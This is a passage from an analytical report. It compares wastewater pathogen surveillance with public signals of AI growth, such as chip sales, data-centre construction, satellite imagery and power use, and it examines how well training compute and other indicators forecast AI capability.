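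Sampling less often increases the amount of sequencing needed much less than laboratory delays do. At the same growth rate, weekly samples need only about 4% more sequencing in total than continuous sampling, because a sample taken later in the week contains more of the virus. A programme with a limited budget should therefore speed up its laboratory before it adds sampling days. However, the formula describes an average outbreak. Rice estimates that a programme would need 1.5 to 3 times as much sequencing to have a 95% chance of detection by the target date, though he had not yet measured how noisy real sequencing data are.

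### National programmes in late 2026

These methods have moved into routine use in England, where the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) runs a wastewater programme called PRISM (Pathogen Risk Intelligence through Surveillance and Modelling). According to UKHSA's *Sewage detectives* (2026), PRISM grew out of the network that monitors sewage for polio and covered about 25 million people in September 2026. It followed a £1.3 million development programme in 2025 (Barron, *Scaling wastewater surveillance for global biosecurity*), and the government has now added £3 million.

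PRISM tests each sample for several pathogens, including norovirus, influenza, respiratory syncytial virus and the COVID-19 virus. It currently records whether each is present but doesn't track trends. For common winter viruses, a positive result will often mean as little as it did at the New York school. UKHSA learns more about norovirus by identifying which strains are circulating. A yes-or-no result is better suited to the targets planned for the coming year, which include measles, mpox, Lassa fever and avian influenza.

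Another problem with avian influenza is that the virus in sewage may not come from people. H5N1 influenza spread through American dairy herds in 2024, and infected cows can have large amounts of virus in their milk. If a dairy discards that milk into a sewer, the sewage can test positive even if no people are infected. Officials would have to test farm workers and trace the source before they knew whether people were infected.

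PRISM also tests untargeted methods alongside PCR, but its new budget is small for that purpose. At the costs Grimm and colleagues estimated, £3 million would pay for about two sites for a year if the aim were to detect a virus like SARS-CoV-2 by the time it had infected 0.01% of the population. That assumes the most sensitive of the three untargeted methods and no enrichment. UKHSA says it will check the reliability of its new data before using them more widely, and it hopes to make the programme permanent. Swiss scientists who already track influenza and COVID-19 in sewage want to look for unknown threats next, according to Euronews' *How sifting through sewage could help scientists spot the next pandemic* (2026).

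## Chip purchases and data-centre construction as early signals of AI growth

Companies develop AI by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips, in data centres that can use as much electricity as a city. Compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models, depends on AI inputs such as chips, electricity, buildings and money. Many of these inputs appear in public records months or years before a new model is released.

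Chip purchases and data-centre construction precede the AI development they support, whereas RNA in sewage comes from infections that have already happened. A finished data centre may stand half empty or serve the users of an existing model. Its closest counterpart in an epidemic would be a packed concert hall, which makes infections possible but doesn't show that anyone has been infected.

Chip purchases and data-centre construction help cause AI growth, whereas virus in wastewater is a by-product of infection. Tracking purchases and construction can therefore give much earlier warning, and governments can act on them directly. Restricting chip sales, for example, could slow AI development. But unlike infected people, who don't control how much virus they shed, companies choose what to build and how much to reveal. They may announce a huge site to impress investors or hide one from competitors.

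Power draw, waste heat and warm cooling water are closer counterparts to sewage data than chip purchases or construction, because they are by-products of running machines. They show that the machines are running now, but not what they are being used for. Much of the public data on both kinds of signal comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps databases of AI chips and data centres, and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks electricity use.

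### Spending plans and long commitments

Large technology companies regularly tell investors how much they plan to spend on buildings and equipment. The IEA reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that the largest of them spent more than $400 billion in 2025, and it expects a further 75% rise in 2026, to more than $700 billion.

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and company accounts cover their spending well. But the spending totals also include items that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

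Annual plans give up to a year's notice of spending, but most of the money goes out late in a project. Epoch AI estimates a cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, the power available to the computing equipment. About $26 billion of this pays for servers and networks, and $12 billion for land, buildings and utilities. Since companies install servers near the end of construction, a jump in actual spending may come only months before a site opens.

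Higher prices can also make spending a misleading sign of growth. If spending rises by 75% while equipment prices rise by 25%, companies get only 40% more equipment. Spending figures therefore need adjusting for prices, much as wastewater readings need adjusting for rain.

Future commitments reach further ahead but are harder to interpret, partly because they can include very long leases. A 30-year lease at $1 billion a year adds as much as $30 billion to a company's commitments, but that total covers 30 years' use of the building.

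Adding up different companies' commitments can count the same data centre twice, once as an AI developer's future rent and once as the owner's construction cost. Epoch AI points out that AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent compute from companies such as Oracle and Amazon.

Companies can also cut their plans if funding becomes harder to get. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Google's owner Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Further growth would then depend more on lenders and investors, so tighter borrowing conditions could be an early sign of a slowdown.

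### Chip sales and memory

Chip orders are mostly private, so public data usually start with sales. Nvidia, the best-known maker of AI chips, reports revenue each quarter. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models and uses estimated prices to work out how many chips Nvidia shipped. For the wider market, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* relies on company comments, analysts' estimates and media reports.

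Counting chips alone would understate growth. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google uses, rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. To compare different chips, Epoch AI's databases use H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same peak speed. Measured this way, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months.

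Company accounts can obscure shifts from one chip to another. Nvidia reported sales of its H100 and H200 together, although the two have different memory, so Epoch AI had to model the switch between them. Memory supply is a separate clue to future growth. The IEA expects a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, an essential part of AI chips, to last at least until the end of 2027. Until the shortage eases, some of the large planned spending may go to higher prices instead of more chips.

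Epoch AI assumes that a chip goes into use one quarter after its sale. Reporting delays take up most of that lead. The estimate of Broadcom's third-quarter shipments came out on 4 November. A chip shipped in mid-August, halfway through the quarter, would have gone into use in mid-November, so the estimate gave less than two weeks' notice. The assumed lag is also hard to check by comparing curves, because steady growth obscures the lead, as it does with wastewater and case counts.

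### Grid requests and permits

Developers can request electricity years before a data centre opens. *Key questions on energy and AI*, an IEA presentation (Kauf, 2026), gives delays in years for grid connections, transformers and new transmission lines. Grid operators publish some of these requests, but developers request far more capacity than they will build.

Suppose a developer wants one 300-megawatt site and applies in three places to see which can connect it first. The queue then shows 900 megawatts. The IEA notes that data centres often oversize their initial grid connections. If the developer asks for 450 megawatts in each place, the queue shows 1,350 megawatts for a site that needs 300. Unless grid operators compare their lists, nobody outside the company can tell that the applications are for one project.

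The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2026* puts the demand of fewer than 100 large planned AI projects at 50 gigawatts, about Britain's peak demand, according to Eastmoney's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026). In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would need more electricity than everyone there now uses at peak times.

The agency's forecast of actual electricity use has changed much less. In its earlier 2026 report, the IEA projected that data centres would use 950 terawatt-hours in 2030. The Outlook's figure is roughly 1,000, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). The IEA had explained that bottlenecks make faster near-term growth less likely, despite the surge in projects.

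Some developers avoid the wait by generating their own power from natural gas. Kauf puts the American pipeline of such projects at 47 gigawatts. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that only about a fifth of the projects have begun clearing land or building. Others may start later, and the agency expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of onsite gas to power data centres by 2030. Even if all of that were in the United States, it would equal 32 to 57% of the current pipeline.

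Onsite power can also hide a data centre from grid statistics. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, Stargate Abilene, a Texas site that OpenAI uses, was to start on its own gas generators and connect to the grid later.

Permits are more specific than grid requests. American data centres normally need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and the applications often list the number of generators and their capacity. Epoch AI can use these figures as a guide to the site's peak demand, although the largest sites increasingly install less backup power than they use. Some local governments don't publish the documents online, and a developer can change the plan after getting the permit.

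### What satellites can see

Free satellite images, available about every three days in good weather, show cleared land and new buildings. Epoch AI uses these and sharper commercial images to work out when construction starts and when roofs are finished. It assumes a building opens 150 days after its roof is finished, or later if cooling and power equipment are still missing. It takes between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026).

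Cooling equipment helps reveal how much power a building uses because computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, estimates how much heat they can remove, and calculates the power of the computers inside. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers gave an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

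The method can produce badly wrong estimates if analysts misidentify the cooling equipment. A Microsoft building in Wisconsin seemed to have 1.5 gigawatts until Epoch AI learned that the building's cooling units were a different type than it had assumed. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the method doesn't work there. Overall, Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

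Its database covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90% interval of 30 to 79%. Sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss. Globaia's *The Build-out*, which charts the same data, reports that only three of 86 sites were in China. By December the database had grown to 96 sites. Some of the growth in its total may therefore come from finding more data centres, just as wider testing can raise case counts without a rise in infections.

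Globaia also draws a straight line between satellite observations several months apart, which can make capacity seem to rise before anyone could have seen it. Interpolation created most of the apparent lead in Bengaluru's sewage data too. Trackers can also disagree about individual sites. Data Center Richness notes in *Data Centers 2026* that Epoch AI had Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, reaching one gigawatt first, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its tracking data to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so outsiders can't easily find out why the two disagree.

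Two satellite-based measures of growth agree fairly well. The IEA found that the capacity of specialised AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months, which implies a doubling time of less than a year. Epoch AI found that the record for power at a single site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. These are different quantities, but both grew much faster than total data-centre electricity use.

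Opening dates are harder to predict than the general trend. Quartz (2026) reported in May 2026 that Epoch AI expected five sites to reach one gigawatt that year. In Epoch AI's late-2026 figures, only two sites had clearly done so, and a third may have. The threshold includes cooling and other overheads, which add 20 to 50% to IT power. Microsoft's Atlanta site ranked fourth by IT power, at 636 megawatts, so even a 50% overhead would leave it below one gigawatt. The other sites may just be late, but the forecast was too optimistic even though it was made only seven months earlier.

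### Power draw and computing power

Electricity companies can see a site's power use almost immediately, but they seldom publish it. Thermal images from drones can help outsiders tell whether a data centre is running. Public electricity statistics are much less detailed and usually annual. The IEA reports that the world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, up 17% in a year, while use at AI-focused sites rose by 50%. The total includes work such as storing files and running websites, so it can hide much of the growth in AI.

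Data centres also use less than their full power capacity, on average 60 to 80% according to Epoch AI, because machines are sometimes idle or need maintenance. A site's electricity use can therefore rise without any new chips.

Epoch AI's figures for the four US sites with the most IT power show that compute per megawatt depends on the chips.

| Site and owner | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per MW |
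|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Colossus 2, SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 | 1,175 |
| Stargate Abilene, Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

New Carlisle has the most power of the four but only the third-largest amount of compute. The ratio of compute to power also changes when a site replaces its chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that the Omaha site's IT power will rise by two-thirds, from 237 to 395 megawatts, by the third quarter of 2028, while its compute will grow 4.5-fold. Someone tracking only power would miss most of that growth, much as changes in shedding can mislead someone tracking only viral load.

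### How much lead reaches the public

To see how publication delays affect these signals, suppose that builders clear land for a data centre in January 2027 and it opens 18 months later. The developer starts a 100-day training run a month after the centre opens and releases the new model three months after the run ends, about seven months after the opening. Developers rarely announce when training starts, so the intervals after opening are guesses.

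The table assumes that satellite findings take a month to publish and uses the delays in chip and electricity data described above.

| Signal | Lead over release (months) | Publication delay (months) | Real-time lead (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing | 25 | 1 | 24 |
| Finished roof | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Chip sales | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Power draw, from annual statistics | 7 | More than 6 | Less than 1 |

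Annual electricity statistics are a poor early signal because the data are already six months old on average when the year ends. Electricity use, the signal most like wastewater, therefore gives the public almost no warning, although an electricity company could see it immediately.

Two years is a much longer lead than the few days that sewage usually gives, but epidemics grow much faster. At the recent growth rate of chip sales, compute would double about 2.7 times in 24 months. An epidemic that doubles every three days would grow by the same factor in eight days. By the same measure, the seven-month lead from chip sales is equivalent to only a little over two days.

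### From a site's power to a training run

An outsider can use a data centre's power to estimate the largest training run it could support. Colossus 2, in Memphis, has an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power. Suppose Nvidia's GB200 servers fill the whole site. Each AI chip in them draws up to 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to include the rest of the server and other computing equipment, which gives 2,088 watts per chip. The number of chips is then

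946,000,000 / 2,088 ≈ 453,000

Each chip can perform about 5 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit calculations per second at peak. Together they equal about 1.14 million H100s, close to the 1.112 million in the table of sites, but this is only a weak check. *Largest AI Data Center* notes that Colossus 2's chip types and numbers are public, and analysts may have used them to estimate the site's power.

A run of 100 days lasts 8.64 million seconds. Chips never work at full speed for the whole run, because they have to wait for data and for each other. If they average 30% of their peak speed, the training compute is

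453,000 × (5 × 10¹⁵) × (8.64 × 10⁶) × 0.3 ≈ 5.9 × 10²⁷ calculations

The 30% is an assumption, and 20 to 45% would be plausible, which is a factor of 1.5 either way. The power estimate adds its usual factor of 1.4. If the two errors are independent, they combine as

e^√[(ln 1.4)² + (ln 1.5)²] ≈ 1.7

The range is therefore about 3.5 × 10²⁷ to 1.0 × 10²⁸ calculations. It would be wider for a site with unknown chips, because compute per megawatt varies by more than half between the sites in the table.

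Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, an error of a factor of 1.7 could place a milestone more than five months too early or too late. A constant error, however, doesn't affect the estimated growth rate, just as losing a constant fraction of RNA in the sewer doesn't affect the estimated growth rate of an epidemic.

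The range also assumes that the developer uses every chip for one training run, but many chips serve users or run smaller experiments. Data on chip ownership don't show how a developer divides its chips among these uses because, as Epoch AI points out, most leading developers don't own the chips they use. The arrangement at a particular site is often secret. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes a newer effort to estimate how much compute each leading developer uses for research, training and serving users, but the estimates are company totals rather than figures for each site.

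If two-thirds of Colossus 2 served users, the central estimate for training would fall to about 2.0 × 10²⁷ calculations, well below the range above. A developer could later move those chips to training and triple the compute for its next model without new chips or construction. Satellite images would look the same, and the site's total power use might hardly change. The IEA notes that training and serving users both cause large, rapid swings in power, so even an electricity company might struggle to tell when this happened.

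## How well compute predicts AI capability and what it misses

More training compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which usually makes the model better at a wide range of tasks. An estimate of the size of a training run is therefore some evidence of how capable the model will be. But two models trained with the same compute can differ greatly in capability, and developers need less compute every year to get the same result.

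### What ten times the compute buys

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and fitted this equation:

ln[y / (1 − y)] = constant + b × log(compute) + period + developer + residual

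Here y is the model's score. The period term captures improvements that all developers share, the developer term captures each developer's lasting advantages, and the residual captures what is particular to one model. Ten times the compute raised the left-hand side by 0.79, so a model that scores 50% would score about 69% with ten times the compute and 83% with a hundred times.

Differences in compute explained only 32% of the variation in scores. Even among models from the same developer and period, those at the 90th percentile of compute efficiency were 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th. The equation implies that two such models with equal compute could score 50% and 78%.

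Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier to compute, which is probably too high. They compared the best model in their first period, Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, GPT-4.5, which had nearly 5,000 times as much training compute. But OpenAI had already released GPT-4, a stronger model than Llama 2, in March 2023, so the comparison starts well below the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about 5-fold a year. At that rate, it would have grown only about 13-fold between the releases of Llama 2 and GPT-4.5.

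### How much less compute the same result needs

The same report, citing a 2024 study, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves 2- to 6-fold a year. At 3-fold, matching today's result next year would take a third of the compute. Mertens and colleagues' estimate is similar, at roughly 3.5-fold a year, based on a shared gain of 7.5-fold between their first and last periods. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites a much wider range of 3- to 60-fold a year. Capability can rise even when training compute falls. OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, but GPT-5 did better on a range of tests.

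Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, combines the two sources of progress into "effective compute":

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

If training compute grows 5-fold a year and efficiency doubles each year, compute accounts for 70% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. Its share falls to 47% if efficiency improves 6-fold a year, and to 28% if it improves 60-fold. Tracking compute could therefore capture anywhere from just over a quarter to most of the progress in AI.

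Some of the disagreement exists because efficiency gains depend on scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. The models tested were tiny by current standards, so applying the result to frontier models requires a large extrapolation. If the result holds at that scale, some apparent progress in algorithms comes from growing compute budgets, and slower compute growth would also slow efficiency gains. That would make compute a better signal of capability than the efficiency figures suggest.

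Changes in algorithmic efficiency alter how much capability a given amount of compute represents, just as changes in shedding per infection alter how many infections a sewage reading represents. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given capability, a warning set at a fixed level of compute comes too late, as a sewage warning does when shedding falls. If efficiency improves 3-fold each year, a training run just below a legal compute threshold would match what a run nine times as large could do two years earlier. *The Closing Window* warns that developers could eventually train dangerous models on small clusters that nobody monitors.

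Viral shedding stabilizes once a new variant has taken over, but algorithmic efficiency keeps improving, so growth in compute understates growth in capability. Forecasters could easily allow for steady improvement. A change in its pace is harder to account for because chip sales and satellite images don't show it.

### Whether compute data improve forecasts

The strict test of wastewater data was whether adding it improved a forecast based on past cases or hospital admissions. Nobody appears to have published the equivalent test for AI, which would check whether adding compute improves a forecast based on past capability.

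The closest study, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), fitted forecasts to older models and tested them on newer ones, using 38 models and six benchmarks. Some forecasts predicted a benchmark score directly from compute or release date. Others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a rating based on users' votes between pairs of answers or a combined score from several benchmarks. The table gives the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

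| Intermediate measure | Forecast from compute | Forecast from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| User rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The release date predicted better than compute in both two-step forecasts and only slightly worse in the direct one. Compute and efficiency both tend to rise over time, so the date reflects both, though it contains no information about a particular training run. The errors are noisy because few of the models were at the frontier. In a separate test, a model's user rating or its scores on other benchmarks predicted its results better than compute did, but those measures only exist once someone has tested the model, so they can't be used as a warning before it is built.

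*One Capability or Many?* (2026) also found little sign that compute adds information beyond a model's release date. The study measured how much of the shared variation in benchmark scores one general factor explained. Among 58 models with known compute, adjusting for release date lowered that share by 16.5 percentage points, while adjusting for both date and compute lowered it by 9.3. This is only indirect evidence, because the study did not test forecasts.

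A proper test of how well compute predicts capability would be hard to run on the models that matter most. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined public records for 62 AI systems. Estimates of training compute were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, whose developers don't release the model itself, including every closed system from 2026. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon, a common measure of capability. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes 50% of the time.

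Steady growth makes it even harder to test how well compute predicts capability. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, note that compute and time horizons both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, slower growth in compute would slow the growth of time horizons in proportion. But two steady trends are consistent with many explanations, just as steadily growing sewage and case curves are consistent with many different lead times. A sharp change in compute would be more informative. There may have been one with Anthropic's Mythos model, which was ahead of the trend in coding. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives an unusually large increase in training compute as one possible reason and chance as another. If compute was the reason, good data on it would have given useful warning.

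### Eight months of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve every game, but frontier models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in November.

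Compute data could not have been used to predict this rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from 1% to 70.3% in eight months. At 5-fold growth a year, training compute increases 2.9-fold in that time. If ARC-AGI-3 scores rose with compute as MMLU-Pro scores do, this increase would raise a score of 1% to 1.4%, and reaching 70.3% would take about 8 million times the compute. Adding a 3-fold annual gain in efficiency would raise the eight-month result to only 1.8%. ARC-AGI-3 scores may well rise more steeply with compute than MMLU-Pro scores do, but even with the efficiency gain, they would have to rise about nine times as steeply to reach 70.3%.

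Someone with perfect compute data in March could reasonably have predicted better models by November, but would have had no basis for predicting that they would solve these games. Past scores on the test wouldn't have helped much either, because scores near zero don't show a trend.

The way testers run a model can also change its score without any new training. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 scored far higher when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. With a similar adapter, GPT-6 Astra's score at its highest effort setting rose from 62.7% to 98.6%. Some earlier models may therefore have been more capable than their scores suggested.

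Even on the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored only 38.6% at medium effort. That run cost $48,090, while the run at the highest effort cost $26,098 because the model needed fewer actions when it reasoned more. The total cost of running a model is therefore a poor guide to its capability.

Doing well on ARC-AGI-3 may not require a large data centre. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, using open-source software that can run offline. Satellite images of large data centres would have given no sign of this result. However, the competition score may not be directly comparable with the results for commercial models, and a program built for one test won't have their general ability.

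Progress on broader measures of capability also sped up when developers changed how they used compute. Epoch AI found strong evidence of faster progress in three of four capability metrics. In the best fit, reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved 2 to 3 times as fast as other models. Their arrival coincided with two changes that developers can make with chips they already have. Developers used more compute to generate answers and relied more on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

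### What happens inside a laboratory

Developers also have models that outsiders can't test, so public assessments of them can come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though METR agreed that catastrophic risks from those models were low. The review came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later.

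*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, the researchers reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the previous pace. They were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

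If this is right, the pace of capability growth can double without showing up in compute data. But the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how researchers analyse the benchmarks. It falls to 1.4 when they include other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

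For overall progress to speed up, the work of individual researchers would have to speed up much more. Suppose compute and algorithmic efficiency each account for half of past progress. For progress to double its pace while compute grows as before, efficiency has to improve three times as fast as it did. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times for this speed-up. Discovering better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that range, or 4 to 9 times.

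By the same arithmetic, a 4-fold speed-up in labour would double the pace of efficiency gains but raise the overall pace by only 50%. Labour would therefore be the more sensitive early signal if anyone could measure it well. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12-fold, but such reports deserve caution. In May, METR (2026) judged that an earlier staff survey gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and framing.

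In August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had been looking for better signals, added revenue and the speed-up in coding to a model that had relied on time horizons (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Less than three months later, the group sharply shortened its forecasts, mainly because of the estimate from Anthropic. It calculated that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic 1.7-fold (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Even the group's most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

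All the forecasters now think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

This is a clear case of an early signal changing a forecast, and the signal came from inside a company. But a result so unlikely under the model may mean that the measurement is wrong as well as the model. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated other trends. They projected that human researchers would be replaced in late 2027 based on the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated, and in mid-2028 based on the speed-up that its staff report. These results offer some support, but they also depend on information from Anthropic.

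### Disagreement about early signs

If the most useful evidence is inside companies, governments may have to collect it themselves. In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that governments should routinely measure what AI systems can do and how people use them, because otherwise officials depend on what companies choose to share. The missing compute estimates and the redacted report both support their argument. Officials would still need access to unreleased models and enough expertise to interpret what they found.

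*Artificial Canaries* (Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone, 2021) suggests a way to choose which AI milestones to monitor. A "canary" is a milestone that gives early warning of a larger change. Experts list milestones and map which ones depend on others. The best canaries are those that would make many further advances possible. AI that speeds up AI research is an obvious candidate, because it could make every later milestone arrive sooner.

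An early-warning milestone needs a clear definition and a reliable measurement. Anthropic's safety policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace seen before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. The company said in November that it might meet this threshold imminently, while Cotra concluded from the public evidence that it already had. Even a well-chosen milestone can leave little time to act. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, went from almost nothing to most of the available points within eight months.

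In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that any sign would make people agree that artificial general intelligence is near. He described an experiment in which smoke filled a room. Three-quarters of people sitting alone reported it, but only a tenth did when two actors beside them ignored it. A fire alarm helps because everyone hears it and knows that others will think it reasonable to leave. Yudkowsky argued that there will be no such signal for AI, and that experts can think a technology is decades away shortly before it arrives.

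The events of November 2026 partly support him. The new estimate changed some forecasts within five days, so evidence can change the views of people who are watching closely. But on the day the AI Futures Project urged a pause or a substantial slowdown, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) set out a very different view. Better data could narrow the disagreement, but it can't guarantee that people will treat the same evidence as an alarm.

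Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change. For example, AI might speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They also see a "growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers and open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. Anthropic's estimate mainly concerns well-defined tasks, so this result is a strong reason not to assume that all research is speeding up equally.

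If they are right, new capabilities give early warning of wider effects, perhaps years of it in medicine. The warning would be much shorter for harms that don't require institutions to change, such as a cyberattack, or for AI research done entirely inside one company.

In the table, lead means the time before a new model's release unless stated otherwise, and stability means how consistently a given reading corresponds to the same capability over time.

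| Signal | Lead | Coverage | Noise | Stability of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre construction | Long: up to about 2 years | Partial: about half of AI compute, few Chinese sites | Moderate | Low: chips, uses and algorithms change |
| Chip sales | Medium: about 7 months | Broad, but not by developer | Moderate | Low: algorithms improve |
| A model's training compute | Usually none: estimates follow release | Poor for closed models | High where undisclosed | Low: the same compute achieves more each year |
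| Benchmark scores | None for capability, possibly years for wider effects | Mostly released models | High: test settings matter | Medium, until scores approach 100% |
| Research speed-up inside a company | Possibly months or more, but untested | Very poor: one company | High: 1.1 to 2.9 times | Unknown |
| Staff reports of faster work | Possibly months or more, but untested | Poor | High | Low: depends on wording and staff judgement |
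| AI company revenue | None for capability | Good for companies that publish accounts | Low | Low: prices and adoption change |
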